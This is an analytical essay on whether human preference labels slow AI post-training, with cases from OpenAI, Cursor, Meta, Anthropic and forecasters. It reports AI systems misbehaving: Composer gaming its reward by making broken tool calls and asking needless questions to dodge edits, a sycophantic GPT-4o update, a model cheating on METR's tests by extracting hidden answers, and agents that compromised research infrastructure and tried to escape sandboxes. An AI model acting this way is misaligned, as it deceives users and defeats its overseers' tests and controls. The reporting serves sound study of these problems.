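Policy experts still first write the rules and label a small number of examples. GPT-4 then reads the rules and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasoning, look for ambiguities in the policy and clarify the wording. They repeat this until they are satisfied, and the result is a classifier, a system that sorts posts into categories. A platform with many posts can also train a much smaller model on GPT-4's labels to classify them.

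Lilian Weng, who co-wrote the post, told Semafor that the method removes the need to recruit a large group of moderators. Finding and training people therefore presumably took up some of the months that the old process required. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did better than lightly trained moderators but worse than experienced ones.

If "months" means 60 days and "hours" means 6 hours, the cycle became 240 times as fast. Since p is at least 1 − 1/S, the work that GPT-4 removed or sped up must have taken more than 99 per cent of the old cycle. But this is labeling for a classifier, not post-training. GPT-4 can apply a new moderation policy as soon as the policy is in its prompt, while an assistant must be retrained and retested when its objective changes.

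If relabeling for an assistant also fell from 60 days to 6 hours, and the rest of the round took 9 days, as post-training did for Olmo 3, the round would shrink from 69 days to just over 9, a speed-up of about 7.5 times. If the rest took 55 days, the speed-up would be about 2.1 times. Both figures are generous, because OpenAI gives no dates for any policy change, and the months may have included discussions that GPT-4 can't shorten. Still, of the deployed systems, OpenAI's comes closest to Anthropic's claim about altering the objective and makes that claim easier to believe.

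### Retraining on what users do

Human feedback can also arrive quickly if a company doesn't have to order it. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a model called Tab that predicts a programmer's next change and offers it as a suggestion. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company trains Tab on whether users accept those suggestions. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

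0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent.

The training method needs on-policy data, so Cursor has to deploy each updated model to users before it can calculate the next update. Rolling out a checkpoint and collecting the data took between one and a half and two hours. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million in two hours. At that rate, the number of requests it received in about five minutes matched the number of comparisons Meta's workers supplied for Llama 2 in 14 weekly batches. Each request is worth less than a preference label, because many requests lead to no suggestion and accepting a suggestion is a cruder judgment than choosing between two answers.

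The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw fewer unwanted ones.

Cursor later extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights and tests the new checkpoint. If there is no serious regression, Cursor deploys it. This cycle allows up to 33 updates a week, compared with about one for Anthropic's team in 2022.

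In live comparisons, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies. Small gains like these are enough when a company can repeat the process several times a day.

Composer receives most of its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If waiting for users took one hour of the five-hour cycle, instant feedback would make the cycle at most 1.25 times as fast. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to slow as agents work on longer tasks and return to the user only every few hours or less often. If users took six hours to respond and the other steps still took four, the cycle would last ten hours, and instant feedback would make it 2.5 times as fast. Waiting for people could then become the main constraint again, even with millions of users.

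The five hours also exclude the work of repairing the reward. Cursor's engineers at first discarded examples in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly. Broken calls therefore carried no penalty, and the model began making them on tasks it was likely to fail. At another point, it started asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed it was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues don't report how long either repair took, but each required someone to find the fault and decide what the model should have done instead.

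Cursor's method needs a product with heavy traffic, and it improves a model already in use. A laboratory can't collect millions of reactions to a model it hasn't released. When laboratories ask people about an unreleased model, they need time to collect and interpret the answers.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company had tested the update.

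OpenAI's researchers had tried several changes separately, found that each looked useful, and combined them. One was a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As at Cursor, the feedback came from users, so OpenAI didn't have to order it from labelers.

OpenAI then ran offline evaluations of the combined model, using fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experts also talked to the model, in what the company calls "vibe checks", to catch problems that scores might miss. Safety evaluations mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Once OpenAI thought the model was an improvement and had run its safety checks, it gave the model to a small share of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions in live use. It measured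 their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, how much they used the model, and which answer they preferred when shown two side by side.

The offline evaluations and the A/B test looked good. Some of the experts thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no deployment test for it. OpenAI trusted the automated tests and A/B results over the experts' impressions, which Willison (2025) considers the biggest mistake of the episode. But the A/B test also measured human preference, so OpenAI was siding with users, who liked the model, over the experts.

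The users' side-by-side choices were also preference labels, so human preferences can still be used to test each update after they are no longer part of the training data. Collecting more of these choices would not have exposed the problem in this case.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, after only two days of monitoring, users' reactions had made the problem clear. The company changed the model's system prompt that night and started a full rollback on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours and finished less than a week after the rollout began.

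OpenAI doesn't say how long the earlier tests took, so its account can't show that evaluation was the longest step. The company promised to add steps afterwards, including testing for sycophancy, letting concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the numbers looked good, and sometimes running an early trial with volunteers. Lambert estimates on his blog, Interconnects AI, that the existing process already produced on the order of hundreds of signals to check before a release. Collecting more may take little time if machines do it, but somebody still has to decide which signals matter when they conflict.

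### From six months of testing to days

The *GPT-4 System Card* reports a much longer period. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before launching it. More than 50 outside experts helped look for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI used their findings to change the model, then tested it again, and was still running internal tests on the launch version on 10 March 2023.

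If, for example, six of the 26 weeks had been spent waiting for labels, instant labels would have made the process only 1.3 times as fast. OpenAI doesn't mention any such wait. It says it took six months partly because it was concerned that a launch would encourage rivals to race and neglect safety. Forecasters it recruited predicted that waiting another six months would reduce this risk. Some of the delay was therefore deliberate, and quicker testing would not necessarily have removed it.

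Testing had apparently become much shorter by 2025. The Financial Times reported that April that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to assess its models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary of that report, attributes it to eight people familiar with the matter and says OpenAI was racing to release new models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that the model in question was o3. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient, and its head of safety systems said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

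Going from six months to one week would save about 25 weeks, far more than instant labels could have saved in any schedule Meta or Anthropic published. But the two periods aren't directly comparable, because the six months for GPT-4 included research and repeated changes to the model, while the days for o3 were the time some testers had. OpenAI may have automated the same work, in which case evaluation had been a technical constraint that it relaxed, or it may have skipped some of the work and accepted more risk.

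Windows Central reports that, according to one person involved with GPT-4, some of the model's dangerous capabilities came to light only two months into testing. A team with a week to test might have released the model without knowing about them.

Testers can start sooner if they accept an unfinished model, much as labelers can start sooner by comparing an older model's answers. METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before the model's release in February 2025. A former OpenAI employee criticised testing checkpoints that the company later changes, but OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. METR had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

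That evaluation ran into a problem that extra speed would not have solved. METR (2026) tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. The model cheated unusually often, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended on how METR treated those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
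|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It relied on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems. The model could complete its attempts without waiting for anyone, but people then had to interpret the scores.

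### The training pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped parts of its training for reasons unrelated to data. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July the company shut down the container service it used for training, which ran programs in isolated spaces, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it made the announcement.

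The restrictions also slowed work outside the two-week pause. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes substantial engineering work and significant delays to frontier research. Many jobs involving the company's new Astra models had to wait until engineers moved them to safer environments. OpenAI later stressed that some research had continued during the pause.

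In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Teams of AI agents then tried to escape from the company's restricted environments and found previously unknown software flaws, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October. The company said the pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

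Human labels could not have been the binding constraint on the paused runs. Labels that arrived a week late during either pause would not have delayed the runs, because training could not have used them any earlier.

Over a year, short waits for labels in every round can add up to more lost time than rare pauses, though the pauses attract far more attention. The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, or 7 per cent of a year. A team with the 16-day cycle from the earlier example, which waits 3 days for labels in every round, loses about 68 days a year.

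The pauses are also connected to the move away from human labels. After the attack on Hugging Face, the work OpenAI stopped in its research clusters included jobs that could run code or use tools capable of reaching the internet. Training on coding tasks with automatic tests usually requires running code and often requires such tools, while a model writing chat answers for people to compare needs neither. When laboratories replaced some human judgments with tasks a computer can check, they removed a possible wait for labels but took on environments they have to secure.

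OpenAI's new monitoring rules also put people back into the training process. When its more capable models do tool-using work, automated investigators pass likely breaches of critical security boundaries to human teams. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Frequent alerts could delay a long run considerably, whether or not its rewards came from human labels. OpenAI hasn't published how often this happens.

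### Intervals between releases

If human labels had set the pace of development, releases might have come closer together as AI feedback spread. The available dates are too few to show whether this happened. In September 2025, Jain wrote that most providers released a new model every few months. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in a little under a year, or about one every ten weeks.

The interval between the company's newest models is similar. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI announced the start of that model's rollout on 3 September 2026. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, dates its successor's release to 17 November, 75 days later. The September pause fell within this interval. If the pause delayed the release by its full 11 days, the interval would otherwise have been 64 days.

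Although ten weeks and 75 days are similar intervals, OpenAI may have put any time it saved into a bigger improvement. The updates to GPT-4o mostly concerned personality and helpfulness, while GPT-6.2 Astra, according to OpenAI, scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost.

Release counts also depend partly on how companies name their updates. All five updates to GPT-4o kept the same name, so a list of model names would show one release, although users received six versions. Cursor can replace Composer several times a day without announcing a new model. If a company starts giving its updates version numbers, its release count will rise even if it updates its models no more often than before.

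Even an accurate list would not isolate the effect of labels. Suppose a developer shortened its release interval from 120 days to 75, each release took three rounds, and every round had once waited a week for labels. Removing those waits would explain at most 21 of the 45 days saved. Shorter safety testing could explain the other 24 days, or even all 45, and the Financial Times report suggests that competition pushed OpenAI to shorten its testing. Extra compute could also shorten the interval by letting the developer run more experiments at once, but the developer might instead use it for longer runs and release less often.

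There is also no clear date when AI feedback replaced human labels. For GPT-4o, OpenAI fine-tuned its models on ideal answers written by people or by other models, then combined reward signals from various sources, including users. Comparing the years before and after this gradual change would also include the effects of better judges, coding agents and verifiable rewards. To separate these effects, a researcher would need internal records from several laboratories that switched at different times.

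## What practitioners report, what laboratories buy and what forecasters assume

No laboratory has released such records, but some people who worked on these models have described what slowed them down. They can name causes that a published schedule leaves out, though they rarely say how many days each one added.

### Researchers' answers about unlimited labor

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies in March 2024 and reported the results in *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). It asked each researcher to imagine that 30 AI copies had replaced each person at the company, with the same skills as the original but thinking 30 times as fast, so that the company had 900 times as much thinking to draw on. Compute for experiments would keep growing at its recent rate,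 and there would be enough extra to run the copies. The researchers estimated how much faster one of their own past projects would have gone and what would have limited the speedup.

Most of them named the time it takes to run experiments. One said experiments were already queuing for compute, so extra labor would not speed things up enormously. Another could think of many things to improve, including model architecture and data selection, but said testing any of them would still take compute.

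They put the overall speed-up at roughly 2 to 20 times and stressed how unsure they were. If the copies did their part of the work almost instantly, a factor of 2 would mean that about half the original time had gone on work they couldn't speed up, and a factor of 20 would mean that about a twentieth had.

None of the researchers' published answers mentions waiting for preference labels. That is weak evidence about labels, because the copies in the scenario could do anything a person can do at a computer, including comparing two responses, which already removed the wait for human labels. The answers suggest that compute would be the next limit, but they can't show that labels weren't one in 2024.

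One researcher said that fine-tuning used only a small fraction of compute and was limited more by talent than by compute. Post-training now takes a larger share of the laboratories' compute, so the answer might be different today. The researchers also said that reinforcement learning experiments tend to have more bugs than most. Estimates of how much faster experiments would go without bugs ranged from 5 per cent to five times, which suggests that some researchers had lost a lot of time to engineering problems.

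Five people is a very small sample, and Forethought found them through its own contacts. It thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress.

### What people who ran RLHF remember

Thomas Scialom led the work on Llama 2 at Meta. A few weeks after its release, he said in Super Data Science Podcast's *Llama 2, Toolformer and BLOOM* (2023) that fine-tuning, RLHF, automatic and human evaluation, and red-teaming together took a lot of time. He didn't single out labeling, although the RLHF step could have included some.

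Scialom also explained why Meta held back the 34-billion-parameter model. It had scored worse on safety than the other sizes, and the team didn't know whether the fine-tuning or the evaluation was at fault. The other models were ready, so he saw no reason to spend another one to three weeks finding out. Faster preference labeling would not have shortened that diagnosis much.

In a later interview, Latent Space's *Training Llama 2, 3 & 4*, Scialom said he started the project with millions of dollars to spend on human data, but didn't know whether he needed 100,000 examples, a million or ten million. He also didn't know how often to retrain the model, because the companies that had done this at scale hadn't published the details. He first planned to buy about 100,000 human-written answers and a smaller number of comparisons. Meta dropped this plan when the model's answers turned out to rival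 the workers'. Scialom first suspected that the workers were bad at the job, but changed his mind after looking at the answers.

Faster human data would have helped here by exposing the bad plan sooner. Experience also helped Meta avoid the wait on Llama 3. The team had learned what to ask people for and knew that models could write the initial examples, so it had Llama 2 produce nearly all of them and kept buying human comparisons.

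By 2024, Scialom still couldn't say how many preference labels a model needs, only that the gains hadn't levelled off. This suggests that more labels would improve quality, but it doesn't show whether teams had to wait for them. Cost certainly mattered. In July 2023, Latent Space estimated that Llama 2's preference data cost about $20 million, or roughly $14 for each of its 1.4 million comparisons. In his earlier academic research, Scialom had used a model in place of human judges because universities couldn't afford that kind of labeling.

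Lambert comes closest to describing a wait for labels. Besides long lead times, he reports that data companies have repeatedly failed to deliver what they had agreed to until the customer threatened legal or financial action. A six-week contract might cost about $500,000, and the buyer should expect to discard more of the early batches than the later ones. A team that had to discard the first two weekly batches would get no usable labels until the third week, even if the supplier delivered on time.

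Lambert says that many new teams avoid human labeling by using AI feedback or existing reward models. Labeling could have seriously delayed these teams if they had used it. But he also says that teams have plenty of time to learn from the data and improve the model after the last batch arrives. An established laboratory can do that work while it waits for the next batch.

Better labels can also be slower to collect. Inspired by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, Lambert asks whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers. A second person might reward flattery less, but the conversation couldn't easily continue until that person had chosen an answer.

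### What Anthropic says still limits it

In its June 2026 account of AI-assisted research, Anthropic doesn't mention preference labels as a limit. Apart from code review, the main human contribution it describes is judgment about which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. It also says progress depends largely on how many experiments a company can run and how quickly the results come back.

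The company gives an example of research done mostly without people, in which Claude agents worked on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute, though the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People had still chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

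Anthropic also tested models on 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Its best model in April 2026 proposed a better next step 64 per cent of the time, according to a Claude judge that could see how the session ended. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. Good researchers therefore still add something when deciding what to try, and faster labels don't help a team that is waiting for such a decision.

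Anthropic had been using AI feedback for more than three years when it published this account. It is therefore good evidence about what limits a laboratory that has already replaced many of its human labels, but not about what limited Anthropic in 2022.

### What data spending can show

Laboratories still pay for human input. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* puts AI companies' spending on outside data at billions of dollars a year, after a steep rise over two years. They spend tens of billions on compute. The difference shrinks if data spending includes employees' time and the compute companies use to generate their own data, which some people guess is about 20 per cent of the total.

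These sums are evidence that laboratories value the data, but not that they wait for it. Suppose one laboratory pays $1 billion for data that arrives while its chips are busy with other work, and another pays $50,000 for labels that hold up a training run for two weeks. The first spends 20,000 times as much but loses no time. For the same reason, higher spending on compute doesn't mean that compute is the slower of the two.

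A laboratory may even spend heavily on data to avoid delays. A company that spends $10 billion a year on compute spends about $27 million a day, so if its chips would otherwise stand idle, it could sensibly pay a data supplier several million dollars extra to deliver a week early. It would then have a large data bill but no wait for labels. Rush fees and late-delivery penalties would be better evidence of delay than the total bill, but laboratories don't publish their data contracts.

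Much of the money spent on human data now buys something other than preference labels. Lambert says the main uses of human data today, apart from preferences, are writing prompts and working on tasks that are difficult for the best models. According to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), labeling companies such as Scale AI have moved from crowdsourced work towards qualified specialists, and OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as examples. So laboratories' spending on people could have risen even if they had removed most preference labels from their training.

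Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI after eight months to sell datasets, expects laboratories to spend more than $100 billion on targeted data in the coming years. He argues in The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data* that most work depends heavily on context and is hard to turn into tasks a computer can grade. A developer may record an expert doing a job well and still not know whether a different approach would have worked. Ho's forecast also promotes his business, but the difficulty he describes is real, and faster labeling wouldn't solve it because the labeler would still need to know how the other approach would have turned out.

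### Expertise as the limit on RL environments

Peter McIntyre makes the strongest case that human input still holds back training. He runs Trajectory Labs, which builds RL environments for several frontier AI companies. He told Transformer that a shortage of human expertise severely limits how fast anyone can build these environments, and that people who try to build them too quickly will "just produce slop". His company's environments train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Designing the tasks takes expert red-teamers, who are in limited supply.

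He has a commercial interest in this view, since customers will pay more for environments they believe are scarce. But he is also admitting that he can't expand quickly, which is awkward for a supplier. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's 2026 article and isn't an environment supplier, is less definite. He thinks laboratories may need to build environments for most parts of AI research if the skills models learn in one environment continue to transfer poorly to other tasks.

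Hiring more people speeds up expert task writing less than it speeds up preference labeling. Suppose a training run needs 1,000 new tasks and an expert takes two days to write and check each one. Fifty experts would need eight weeks, and 200 would need two. If only 50 people in the world can do the work well, it can't take much less than eight weeks, however much the laboratory pays. Almost any careful reader can compare two chat answers, so a laboratory that needs preference labels quickly can usually find more workers.

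An environment also stays useful longer than a set of comparisons, because a new model makes its own attempts and the scoring method still works. But it loses its value once the model nearly always succeeds, which is why Microsoft AI drops such tasks from training. Laboratories therefore keep needing harder environments as models improve, much as they used to need comparisons of the newest model's answers.

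Whether a shortage of expert-built tasks makes a round longer depends on what else the laboratory can train on. A laboratory with thousands of coding tasks can continue with those while experts build the first set for law or biology. The shortage then limits which skills improve but doesn't delay the round, unless the laboratory refuses to release a model without the missing skill.

Removing preference labels would not relieve this shortage. An AI judge that can pick the better of two answers may still be unable to design a realistic attack or a test that a model can't cheat. The switch to automatic checks may even have increased the demand for experts. McIntyre acknowledges that the limit may eventually ease. AI systems that could build good environments would ease it more than faster labeling would.

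### Whether missing data would slow automated research

Forecasters disagree about how much a shortage of data would matter if AI systems took over AI research. Davidson considers a software-driven "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up progress by improving the methods used to build their successors, without much new hardware. He argues that data shortages would slow this process but not stop it.

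He points out that researchers can use the same data in every experiment, so running ten times as many experiments doesn't require ten times as much data. This applies directly to preference labels. Forecasts of this kind of explosion also extrapolate improvements in software, which let developers get the same capabilities from less data and compute.

Davidson does expect two kinds of delay. The first is that developers now improve their data largely by drawing on what human experts already know. Once AI systems are better than the experts, improving the data will require creating better examples than any that exist, which is harder. The second, which he calls a "paradigm tax", comes from new methods. Today's models learned current techniques from a vast amount of human writing and code, but nobody will have written tutorials for a technique that an AI system has just invented. Laboratories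 can make up for this with synthetic examples or better learning methods, but that takes time.

Davidson argues that a handicap at every stage doesn't prevent acceleration. If three successive advances would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and each takes 50 per cent longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. The total rises from 21 months to 31.5, but each advance still takes half as long as the last. He would be surprised if data problems made the whole explosion take more than twice as long. The argument depends on the handicap staying roughly constant, and it would fail if good data became much harder to make at each stage.

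Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, doubts that the explosion would begin so easily. He told Transformer that AI research combines many skills that people learn through experience, such as designing experiments and running huge computing clusters. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some depends on studies that nobody has done. Even a model that needed far fewer examples would have none to learn from in these cases.

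Reed thinks even an ambitious effort to create the data would take months or years. He imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and explaining their work aloud. Developers would need months of recordings before they could begin, the first attempt to train on them would fail, and learning to use this new kind of data would take longer still. Like Newman, who argued that some research activities would be much harder to speed up than others, Reed expects the slow parts to determine how long the process takes, and he thinks they could add several years.

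The two are closer than they seem. Forethought's article acknowledges that data shortages might significantly delay the point at which AI systems can do AI research at all, which is the stage that worries Reed most. They differ mainly over how well training on some tasks will carry over to others, and over how quickly developers can buy the data they lack. Davidson told Transformer that "The market economy will find a way." He also calculates that 1,000 people in a given job could record more than 300 years of experience in four months. But he is describing a later stage, when models learn as efficiently as people do, and Reed objects that developers must first reach that stage with models that learn less efficiently.

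On either view, removing preference labels would save little time. If Davidson is right that experiments can share data, faster labeling matters mostly when the objective changes. If Reed is right, the main wait is for data that takes months to create. Cutting a one-week wait for labels from a project that also spends 180 days gathering new data would make it only about 4% faster.

Preference labels could become important again if laboratories want to teach models research judgment. An experienced scientist might compare two research plans and choose the more promising one, which would be a preference label that very few people could provide. An AI judge could replace that scientist only if it already had the judgment the laboratory was trying to teach.

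### Whether compute would limit abundant labor

Davidson accepts that compute might stop the explosion even if data doesn't. Some new methods show their value only in large models trained on a lot of data, so researchers need enough compute for a large run to test them properly. If holding training compute constant would halve the pace of software progress, he thinks that could very plausibly prevent the explosion.

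Others think that plentiful labor could make up for scarce compute. AI researchers could stop failing runs early, fix bugs before they waste a run, or learn more from small experiments. One of Forethought's interviewees thought that using smaller models wherever possible would make experiments ten times as fast, while another expected a speedup of only 15 to 20 per cent. More labor would help small experiments most, because they are already limited mostly by how fast people can write the code. The disagreement is largely about how often results from small experiments hold for large models.

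The estimates of substitution between compute and research labor at four AI companies, mentioned earlier under Amdahl's law, depend on the same question. Counting all research compute gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means that labor can readily replace compute. Counting how many experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models gives −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is within statistical error of zero, which would mean that labor can't replace experiments at all. Both figures rely on patchy data and much guesswork.

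The dispute matters for preference labels because abundant AI labor would speed up the steps around them. In the earlier 16-day example, human labels take 7 days and training takes 3. Suppose AI systems make engineering, evaluation and decisions ten times as fast, while labeling and training take as long as before. The cycle falls to 10.6 days, and human labeling becomes its longest delay. Instant labels would then cut the cycle to 4 days, a 2.65-fold speed-up, compared with 1.23-fold when people did the other work. Anyone who forecasts very fast AI research therefore has to assume that laboratories no longer wait for human labels.

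If compute is the limit, the gain is much smaller. If engineering, evaluation and decisions were just as fast but the training run took 30 days, the cycle would take 37.6 days with human labels and 31 days with instant ones, so instant labels would make it 1.21 times as fast.
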